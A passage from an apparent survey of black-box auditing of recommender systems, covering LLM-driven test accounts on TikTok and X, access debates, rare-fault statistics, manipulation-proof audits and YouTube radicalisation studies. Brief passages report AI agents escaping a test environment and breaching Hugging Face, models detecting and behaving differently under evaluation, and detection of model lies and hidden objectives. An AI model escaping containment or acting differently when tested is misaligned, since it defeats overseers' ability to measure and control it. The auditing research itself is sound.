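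Users also audit algorithms without any researcher asking them to. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase for the ways ordinary users "detect, understand, and/or interrogate problematic machine behaviors" during their normal use of a product. They collected 15 cases, on platforms including Yelp and Google Translate. In the best-known case, from 2020, Twitter users noticed that the software cropping photographs to fit the timeline tended to keep white faces and cut out Black ones. They posted test pictures, checked one another's results and argued about explanations. Twitter, which had tested the software for bias before introducing it, later switched it off.

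Everyday users are good at finding faults that no auditor thought to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. But people share striking failures and rarely post correct results, so their examples can't show how often a fault occurs.

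The cropping case was also easier to check than a feed, because anyone could upload the same photograph and see whether it was cropped the same way. In one of the 15 cases, a group of TikTok users concluded that the For You page, TikTok's main feed, was suppressing posts by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. Nobody outside the company could rerun the feed to check how many views those posts would otherwise have received.

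### Test accounts that read the content

Scripted accounts usually follow crude rules, such as watching any video with a certain hashtag, but a language model can help them select videos more precisely. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts, nearly all with an assigned topic and stance, such as opposition to vaccines. GPT-4.1 checked each video's description and audio transcript for a match. If the video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it. On hand-labelled test videos, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95 percent of the time and the stance at least 90 percent of the time.

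Yan and Wu froze their accounts' profiles before measuring, but Pecher and colleagues let theirs keep engaging for 9 or 15 days to see how the feed would change in response. These accounts encountered more than 80,000 different videos. Personalisation was much stronger for cooking, the neutral comparison topic, than for vaccines, climate change or the flat earth theory. US politics was the exception among the polarising topics, with strong personalisation and a gradual drift towards left-leaning videos. Earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events may explain the drift, in which case it would reflect the events of late 2025 and early 2026 as much as TikTok itself.

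In this design the model only classifies videos, and a fixed rule decides how the account responds to them. This makes the behaviour easy to describe and repeat. It also means that the simulated user likes and bookmarks every video on a favourite subject.

### Separating the profile from the behaviour

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, let the language model choose the actions as well. They start from a formal model of the feed. An account has signals S, the attributes that the platform can see or infer, such as a stated age. It also has a history H, which lists everything the platform has shown it and everything it did in response. The platform's algorithm A turns the two into probabilities for the next item Z, and the behaviour policy π turns that item into probabilities for the next action B:

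Zₜ ~ A(S, Hₜ₋₁)

Bₜ ~ π(Zₜ)

The item and the action become part of the history, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the auditor summarises the run in one outcome Y, such as the share of posts that were political.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how the platform responds to a stated age of 55 (s₁) compared with 25 (s₀). Morosini and colleagues define the policy-conditional signal response as

Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

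This is the average outcome for accounts that state the older age minus the average for accounts that state the younger one, when all of them follow the same policy. A comparison of real users measures something else:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

When a system adapts to its users, its policy changes along with the user's age, because older and younger people behave differently. For example, political posts might make up 50 percent of what 55-year-olds see and 30 percent of what 25-year-olds see, and the older group might also like more political posts. To explain the 20-point gap, the auditor needs an account that states an age of 25 but behaves like the older group. If that account sees 48 percent political posts, the stated age explains 2 points of the gap and the behaviour explains 18.

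Two accounts that follow the same policy can take different actions. If a stated age of 55 causes an account to see a few more political posts on the first day, the account has more of them to like, and its feed may become even more political. Δ_π includes this whole chain of effects.

Morosini and colleagues overstate the case when they say that existing audits fail to separate signals from behaviour. In the location test by Mosnar and colleagues, both accounts in a pair watched every video in the same way and differed only in the country they appeared to be in, so the test used one policy with two signals. The language model adds a policy that responds to the content of a post, roughly as a person with certain views might.

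### Fourteen personas on X

They tried the method on X, formerly Twitter, from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, by combining demographic details from US census figures with the Pew Research Center's political types. For each post, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the persona's description and had it choose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

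The experimenters planned 1,120 accounts, 80 per persona, in four equal groups. In one group, the profile matched the persona. In each of the others, they changed one signal: the birth date for age, the display name for gender or the internet address for location. The instructions to GPT-4o stayed the same, so an account's profile could give an age of 70 while its behaviour followed a persona of 35. Because many accounts failed X's verification, only 826 ran, or about 15 per persona in each group. The experimenters recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts.

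Every account divided its time between X's two feeds. The For You feed is algorithmic, while the Following feed shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. For each kind of content, Morosini and colleagues calculated

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Content | Share in Following | Amplification in For You | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
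| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |

The percentage increases for rare content make the change in the feed look larger than it was. Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent of what an account saw, while political posts rose from 38 to about 43 percent. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures measure the effect of switching feeds, not of ranking alone.

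The averages hide a large difference between personas. The For You feed amplified toxic posts by 80.3 percent for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones (−4.0 percent). Each figure is relative to that group's own Following feed, so part of the difference could arise if left-leaning personas chose to follow milder accounts. The For You feed amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, by 22.3 and 24.5 percent. It did not amplify left-leaning posts for either group, and it reduced them by 17 percent for right-leaning personas.

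A feedback loop probably didn't create the tilt to the right. On the accounts' first day, when X had little data on their behaviour, it amplified right-leaning posts by 29.8 percent, compared with 23.3 percent over the whole period. Amplification of polarising posts fell from 48.4 to 32.3 percent. As X collected more data on the accounts, the extra exposure shrank a little and then levelled off.

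*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), another audit of X in the same election period, partly supports Morosini and colleagues' results. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used 120 accounts that did not engage with posts, and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed people posts from outside their own networks. A tilt to the right is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o's behaviour. However, Ye and colleagues also found that users on both sides saw mostly posts from their own side, whereas Morosini and colleagues found no amplification of left-leaning posts even for left-leaning personas.

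### Small averages and varied effects

For the changed profiles, the outcome was the difference between the two feeds in percentage points. Age, gender and location made hardly any difference when averaged over all the personas. Of the 18 estimates, one for each combination of three signals and six kinds of content, two were significant at the 5 percent level. An older stated age increased the extra toxic content by 0.8 points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising content by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

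An average near zero can mean that the signal has no effect on X's feeds, or that its effects on different users cancel out. If an older age adds 3 points of political content for one persona and removes 3 for another, the average is zero although both feeds have changed. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated the effects separately for each persona. Of the 252 results, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of content, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero.

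If this is right, an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular group. But the evidence is thin, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. Each persona's result comes from comparing roughly 15 accounts with 15 others. The usual methods tend to understate uncertainty with groups that small, which would make the joint tests reject the null hypothesis too often.

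One check would be to split the unchanged accounts into two random halves and run the same tests, which should show no difference between them. The experiment accidentally includes a small check of this kind, because one persona's location "changed" from California to California. The proxy service set locations only by state, so X probably detected no change, and any apparent effect of location for that persona would be noise.

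### A user who never changes their mind

Because the policy was fixed, the experimenters could set each persona's politics before it saw any posts. They could then compare left-leaning and right-leaning personas whose politics the feed had not influenced. In a study of real users, a person's recorded politics may already be partly a product of the feed.

Because of the same feature, the experiment covered only part of the feedback loop. The accounts tested how engagement changes what the system shows, but by design they left out how the feed changes what the user thinks. GPT-4o also judged each post with no memory of the previous ones, so a persona couldn't recognise an argument it had already seen ten times, or be gradually persuaded by it. These accounts therefore could not reveal whether X's feed gradually radicalises people or puts them off politics. Some simulations do let the user change.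 *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes an artificial forum in which agents' interests can shift after they engage with a thread, but it does not test a real platform.

Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o need not behave much like a person, because any bias in the model affects accounts with changed and unchanged profiles alike, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes it. This holds only for a bias that adds the same amount to both. If GPT-4o engages so much that X relies on its clicks and gives little weight to the account's profile, the measured effect of a stated age will be smaller than it would be for a less active user. They acknowledge that the model's habits may have influenced the amplification figures.

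The accounts had odd habits. They were instructed to take at least one action every five posts, but they acted on about 63 percent of posts. They opened the replies to 57 percent, liked about 6 percent and followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. Opening replies so often may have misled X about what the personas enjoyed, since people also open replies to posts that annoy them.

Over-engagement is a known problem with simulated users. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes prompts to limit it, among them a reminder to the agents that people usually take very few actions.

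The evidence that language models imitate people comes largely from other tasks. Morosini and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3, given demographic backstories, approximated the distribution of opinions in surveys, but answering a survey is very different from scrolling through a feed. *PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a benchmark of 5.57 million actions by 5,862 real users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter. However, it covers only posts that people engaged with. It therefore omits the decision to do nothing, where the accounts on X look least human.

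*Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) warns that when an agent behaves like a person, this is not enough to infer that the same mechanisms produce the behaviour. For example, an agent could like the same posts as a person during an ordinary week but respond quite differently when the feed changed.

### X since 2024

The figures from November 2024 apply to a ranking system that X has since replaced. In January 2026, X announced that its feed now ranks posts with a model based on the architecture of Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post and replaces features that engineers had designed by hand.

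X published the code, but this doesn't settle whether the tilt remains. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that biases once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model, where reading the code won't reveal them. An auditor could run the 14 personas again, but the new model would be only one possible reason for any difference in the results, because the first run took place in the weeks around a presidential election, when the supply of political posts was far from normal.

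## What query access can and cannot reveal about a system

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor who studies only a system's training data or design can't tell how the finished system treats people, because the same data or design can produce many models that behave differently. X's published code has this limitation. Querying the finished system avoids it, because the results are evidence about that particular system. Cen and Alur therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit.

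Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum for an audit, while Casper and colleagues regard it as insufficient for a rigorous one. These positions are compatible but lead to different demands. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see weights and internal documents whenever the stakes call for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur would start from queries and add further access where a particular test needs it.

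### The case for and against queries alone

Cen and Alur argue for query access partly on practical grounds. The company can keep its trade secrets, the same test still works after the company rebuilds its model, and an auditor can try inputs that no user has sent yet. But Cen and Alur concede that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of US law takes intent into account.

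Facebook's News Feed is an example of what inside information can add. Around 2017, one part of the ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Test accounts might have found many angry posts in the feed, but they couldn't have shown that someone had set the weight at five.

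Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries for several reasons. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures unlike those they thought to test for. Queries also don't show which part of a system is responsible for an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request first. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. And when an auditor finds a fault, the queries are little help in fixing it.

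An auditor with access to the model's weights has more options than one with only query access. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search directly for inputs that cause failures. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability remains despite the safety training.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With queries alone, the auditor can collect any number of conversations in which it doesn't, but the next one might still be different. With access to the model's internal calculations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If no classifier can, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander in this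 way. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

The evidence on how much internal access helps is mixed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective hidden in the model, while a team limited to queries did not. It also cites a comparison of methods for detecting deception, in which internal access gave only a slight advantage.

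Companies resist giving more access because they fear leaks of trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or having them work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. On-site work can still be very restricted. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

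### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and colleagues think the dispute over access has neglected the data and computing power that auditors also need. They measured how much access, data and computing power each improve an audit, and whether more of one can make up for less of another.

In their experiments a small neural network, called a probe, stands in for the auditor. They train it to answer the audit's question from whatever the auditor would be able to see, and then vary three resources:

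- Access starts with the system's outputs alone. The next level adds the raw score or probabilities behind each output, and further levels add the system's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation, beginning with the one nearest the output.
- Data is the number of queries.
- Compute is the size of the probe.

They trained the probe 64 times for every combination of the three and tested it on cases it had not seen. Level curves drawn through the results join combinations that give equally good audits, as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. If one curve passes through "full access, 100 queries" and "outputs only, 1,000 queries", an auditor who is refused full access could get the same quality by making ten times as many queries. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

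The table gives the main results. For the first task, it shows the average error in the estimated gap, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. For the other two, it shows the probability that the probe scores a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Systems audited | More data or compute | More access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
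| Estimate the fairness gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Compute cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and data by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect answers that the developer has replaced | 1,500 small classifiers | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model, and compute rarely helps | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
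| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less |

The fairness result makes sense because the outputs contain everything the auditor needs to calculate the gap, and the main limit is how many outputs the auditor has. However, compute may have helped mainly because the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap. An auditor who simply counts the answers for each group needs almost no computing power.

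In the second task, the developer sometimes reported the system's answer to a different input. A probe that saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because either answer is plausible on its own. When the probe could see the system's internal calculations, it sometimes detected the substitution, because those calculations have to fit the input as well as the answer. Even with every layer visible, its average score was 0.69, which is far from reliable detection.

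The classifiers in these two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three small hidden layers each, and Goyal and colleagues trained them all on artificial data. Nobody knows whether the same trade-offs hold for a commercial hiring filter, let alone a recommender system whose outputs depend on months of history. The researchers also trained the probes on examples they had already labelled as honest or manipulated, which a real auditor would rarely have.

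The third task used real language models. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other types. For two of the models, they did no better than guessing on one of those types, and more access sometimes made the results worse. A regulator who relied on the 0.99 figure would badly overestimate what the audit could detect.

### Faults that random queries miss

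More queries make an average more precise, but they are an inefficient way to find something rare. Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of all inputs and the auditor tries n inputs at random. Each query misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the whole audit misses it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, an auditor sampling inputs at random needs about 3/p queries for a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once. A fault in one input per 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries to find at that level, and an auditor who stops at 10,000 will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce the same fault about 100 times a day.

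By the same formula, if 10,000 random queries reveal no fault, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that any fault affects fewer than about one input in 3,300.

Feeds are even harder to audit because a fault may depend on an account's whole history, so each account counts as one query. Morosini and colleagues used 826 accounts, which were not a random sample of X's users. Even a random sample of that size would have had a 95 percent chance of including an affected account only if the fault affected at least one account in 276.

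An auditor who has some idea where the fault lies can do much better than the formula suggests. The formula also treats every query that doesn't reveal the fault as equally uninformative, which wastes information when the system is a chatbot. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so each query has some probability, perhaps a tiny one, of producing the harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest of these probabilities in a sample grows predictably as the sample gets larger. By extending this trend, they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast depends on the tested queries showing the trend. If a fault occurs only after one particular phrase, queries without that phrase may provide no evidence of it.

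For faults of that kind, even a clever choice of queries may not help. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, consider M versions of a system that all do their job equally well. Each version behaves unusually in one situation, a different one for each, and the auditor has to work out which version the company is using. A query about one situation either reveals the unusual behaviour or rules out a single version. After n queries, the auditor's chance of naming the right version is at most

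(n + 1)/M

where the 1 comes from a final guess among the versions that remain. With 1,024 versions, a 90 percent chance of success takes 921 queries, or nearly one per version. If the unusual situation is an exact combination of ten yes-or-no details, there are 1,024 possibilities. With twenty details there are more than a million, and this is the sense in which the task is exponentially hard.

The auditor needs even more samples when the unusual behaviour is only a slight change in probabilities. If the system chooses a certain action 52 percent of the time instead of 50 in just one of 64 possible situations, the auditor needs roughly 160,000 samples to detect this.

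These results depend on the strong assumption that each query can expose only a few of the possible versions. Shihab and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A robot crossing an 8-by-8 grid by a shortest route has 3,432 routes to choose from, but an auditor can identify the route with 14 queries by asking which way the robot goes at each step, because each answer rules out many routes. A large number of possible behaviours therefore does not by itself make an audit hard. They also built their hard case for the purpose, and whether commercial systems resemble it is an open question.

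*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a related result for situations that matter to users but rarely come up in tests. If an auditor can expect at most a few test queries to fall in such a situation, the error in the audit's estimate can't be reduced below a certain level, even if the auditor chooses each query based on the previous answers. Examining the model's internals avoids this limit, which supports Casper and colleagues where rare faults are the main worry.

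### When the auditor gets different answers

The calculations so far depend on the system giving an auditor the same answers as everyone else. Cen and Alur at one point call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but they also list protection against manipulation as future work. The guarantee holds only if the system can't distinguish auditors from users, or treats them the same.

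Regulators often have to announce an audit in advance, and their queries can be easy to recognise. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta monitored what Japanese regulators searched for in its public library of advertisements and removed the scam advertisements that those searches would find. It did not check advertisers systematically, so the regulators' searches gave a false impression of compliance. An audit can also go wrong without any attempt to deceive. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of polarisation in 2020, so the researchers were partly studying a different system from the one they meant to study.

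With language models, the difference may come from the model itself. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joe Needham and others, which found that large language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves more carefully whenever a prompt looks like a test, the audit will underestimate its faults, and more queries of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. Prompts taken from real conversations are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, but this helps only if nothing else about the session suggests a test.

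### Checking answers against known cases

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is harder to mislead. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects cases with independent evidence of the right answer, such as posts that clearly comply with a platform's rules. The auditor submits them and calculates the fairness gap and the error rate. Altering answers to look fair usually makes some of them wrong, so the auditor flags the company if the error rate is higher than an honest, competent system would produce.

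This works only under certain conditions:

- The company must not know the auditor's cases. If it does, it can always find answers that look both fair and accurate, so a public benchmark gives no protection.
- The auditor's labels must be accurate enough for an honest system to pass.
- The correct answers must themselves differ between the groups. If they are perfectly balanced, the smallest change that makes the system's answers fair also moves them closer to the labels, and the check will never detect it.

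Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of celebrities and on US census data about employment. It worked well for judging whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Honest models have similar error rates on this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit. As the number of queries grew, the unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero. On the harder tasks, a company could still hide some unfairness after 5,000 queries, because honest models also make many mistakes there and altered answers are hard to tell from ordinary errors.

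Black-box auditing suits content moderation or lending much better than recommendation feeds. An auditor may be certain that a moderation filter should allow a particular post, but there is no correct video to recommend next to a fifteen-year-old who has just watched a recipe.

### Hiding the audited queries

A company that knows exactly which queries count needs to change very few answers. In a balanced audit of 400 queries, two altered answers can be enough to hide one percentage point of unfairness. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a procedure in which the company doesn't know which answers the auditor will use:

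1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The company runs its system on all of them and commits to the answers with a cryptographic record, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone look up entries in a database without the database's owner learning which ones.
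4. The auditor calculates the fairness gap. The subset also includes a few checks, for which the auditor already has the system's ordinary answer, for example from using the public service as a customer. A mismatch on any of these exposes the manipulation.

Each cryptographic retrieval took only about a tenth of a second with a one-gigabyte database, and the company doesn't have to modify its model.

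Hiding the audit gives a useful but modest gain in detection. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, Godinot and colleagues simulated a company that wanted to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups. With 20 checks, an ordinary audit caught it 37 percent of the time and a hidden audit 60 percent. Because an unlucky draw could make it fail the audit, the company makes its answers fairer than the rule requires. In all seven simulations this meant removing the whole gap instead of half, which roughly doubled the share of altered answers. A company willing to take a greater risk of failing could alter fewer answers and would be harder to catch.

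The method is much weaker when one group is small. On a set of social media posts in which the smaller language group made up 8 percent, even 50 checks detected the manipulation less than 3 percent of the time. The gap was also under one point, so hiding it required altering few answers. Auditors can reduce the problem by sampling the groups equally. They also need a legal power or an agreement that makes the company answer every candidate query, and those queries need to represent the system's real use. Otherwise, the company could behave well on the agreed set and differently elsewhere.

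Hiding the selection doesn't prevent a model from detecting a test, because the company and its model can both identify the whole candidate set as part of an audit. The checks would catch a model that behaves differently in the audit than it does for customers, but not one that detects the same test question in both settings.

An auditor of a feed cannot send the company a list of inputs, because the feed depends on what each account has done. Auditors can use undisclosed test accounts instead, as long as the platform treats them like ordinary users. TikTok may not have treated the accounts used by Mosnar and colleagues this way. An auditor can check by replaying a real user's history on a test account and comparing its feed with the records the user donated.

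## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

An account that always plays the next recommended video can show where YouTube's recommendations lead, but few people watch YouTube that way. Records of real browsing show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. In the early 2020s, researchers using these two methods seemed to reach opposite conclusions about whether YouTube steers people towards extremist videos.

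### Conflicting results on YouTube

In 2019 YouTube announced changes to its recommender that it said would reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Most of the studies in this dispute cover the years after those changes.

The largest audit with test accounts was by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*. They trained 100,000 accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political categories for 30 seconds each. The account then opened a new video and played the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. To place a video on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), they looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and calculated

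slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

where C and L are the numbers of conservative and liberal public figures whom those people followed. For the accounts trained on the most right-leaning videos, the average slant of the right-wing videos they played rose from 0.78 to 0.83 along the trail. On the left it moved from −0.80 to −0.86. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content".

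In the journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues are more cautious. They now report a rise on the right from 0.77 to 0.79, and call shifts of this size "unlikely to be democratically impactful". Their stronger evidence concerns channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of recommendations leading to these channels rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then fell. About 36 percent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

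*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and five co-authors, analysed the real browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. On average, people's viewing of radical videos did not increase over the months or within a viewing session. People often reached these videos from other websites, and those who watched them tended to read similar material elsewhere.

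The panel showed what people clicked, but not what YouTube had offered them. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to record both for 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. It distinguished "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

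Only 6 percent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent accounted for four-fifths of the time spent on such videos. About 85 percent of the views came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. To count "rabbit holes", Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
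| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The visits in the last row are extremely rare, but three percent of participants made such a visit within about five months, and YouTube has a vast number of users. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

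Their last two conditions also assume that a subscription reflects the user's own demand, but someone may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube recommended it a year earlier. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports later experiments with human viewers, likewise points out that Chen and colleagues' results leave open whether recommendations introduced people to these channels. The role of outside links is also easy to exaggerate, since they brought in 47 percent of the views of extremist channels but also 41 percent of the views of ordinary ones.

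The results from the test accounts and the browsing records don't strictly contradict each other. Haroon and colleagues' audit measured what happens to someone who follows every recommendation. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that they had no data on what real users click. Chen and colleagues found that hardly anyone who wasn't already a subscriber followed these particular recommendations.

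### The amplification paradox

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West named this conflict the amplification paradox and asked why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people's consumption of it. To answer this, they simulated a simple recommender together with users who have their own tastes.

The simulation has 600 users, lined up from the most left-wing to the most right-wing, and 600 items on five topics. There are 75 far-left items, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far-right. A table called the utility matrix gives the value mᵢⱼ of each item j to each user i. All items on a topic have the same value to a given user, and a curve for each topic sets how that value changes along the line of users:

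mᵢⱼ = γⱼ × BetaBinomial(i; αⱼ, βⱼ)

α and β set the position and width of the curve, and γ sets the area under it. The curve for centre items is broad, so these items have some appeal for nearly everyone. The curve for far-right items is close to zero for most users and rises steeply at the right-hand end.

The recommender knows nothing about these values. It scores items by what similar users have watched, with the calculation that ranked the fasting clip above the comedy sketch for the teenager, and in each round it offers the user 20 items. The user then picks one in either of two ways:

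- Under random choice, every item on offer has the same chance.
- Under utility-informed choice, an item's chance is proportional to its utility. If three items have utilities of 1, 1 and 8, the user picks the last one 80 percent of the time.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first let each user watch about 60 items by utility-informed choice, to give the recommender data. They then replaced one user's history with a single item and observed what happened next.

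When users chose items at random, the share of extreme items grew wherever they started. For users who started with one far-right item, far-right recommendations rose from about 13 to about 17 percent in 20 steps. This resembles the audits with test accounts.

Under utility-informed choice, the result reversed. Users who started in the centre rarely received or chose far-right items. Even users who started on the far right did not choose far-right items more often than they would have without a recommender. On average, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme items.

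This comparison depends on an estimate of what people would watch without a recommender. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assume that they would choose from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. The share of topic q in user i's choices would then be

rᵢ(q) = (sum of mᵢⱼ over the items on topic q) / (sum of mᵢⱼ over all items)

They call this the topic's relative utility. The recommender amplifies a topic for a user if the topic's share of what the user watches is above its relative utility, and deamplifies it if the share is below.

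Take user 540, who is nine-tenths of the way towards the right-hand end. With the parameters from the simulation, and after multiplying all utilities by 600 to get convenient numbers, a far-right item is worth about 3.3 to her, a right item 3.9 and a centre item 1.3. Left and far-left items are worth almost nothing. The totals are:

- far right: 75 × 3.3 ≈ 248
- right: 125 × 3.9 ≈ 488
- centre: 200 × 1.3 = 260

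The sum is 996, so the relative utility of far-right items is 248/996, or about 25 percent. Suppose she watches 60 recommended items and 9 of them, or 15 percent, are far-right. This is below 25 percent, so the recommender has deamplified the far right for her. But far-right items make up only 12.5 percent of the catalogue, so an auditor who compared her viewing with the catalogue would report that the recommender had amplified them.

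The simulation's items are political only in their labels. The far-right items behave as they do because they are niche, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that videos about Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. Most people ignore a carpentry video when YouTube recommends one, but someone who clicks at random will click on it as readily as on any other, and the recommender treats the click as a sign of interest.

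Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the simulation to an existence proof. It shows that a recommender can lead random clickers towards niche content and still reduce how much of it ordinary users watch, but not that YouTube works this way. They ran it with only one set of parameters, which they consider reasonable. The simulated users' tastes also never change, whatever they watch.

The baseline without a recommender also assumes that user 540 knows all 600 items and weighs them perfectly. On YouTube, someone without recommendations would depend on searches, subscriptions and links from friends, and might never find a niche video they would have liked. A more realistic baseline could put the far-right share well below 25 percent, and the deamplification might disappear.

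### Replaying real users

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took the comparison to YouTube itself. Horta Ribeiro and West were among the co-authors. Instead of inventing tastes for their test accounts, they copied the viewing histories of real people from a panel of 87,988 Americans, whose desktop browsing the market research company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each person they chose, they took a stretch of 120 videos and proceeded as follows:

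1. Four test accounts watched the person's first 60 videos in the original order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One account, the control, went on to replay the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stopped copying and followed fixed rules for 60 videos. One always played the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar. Another picked at random from the top 30 videos in the sidebar, and another from the top 15 on the homepage.
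4. The researchers compared the political slant of the videos that the accounts had watched in the second half.

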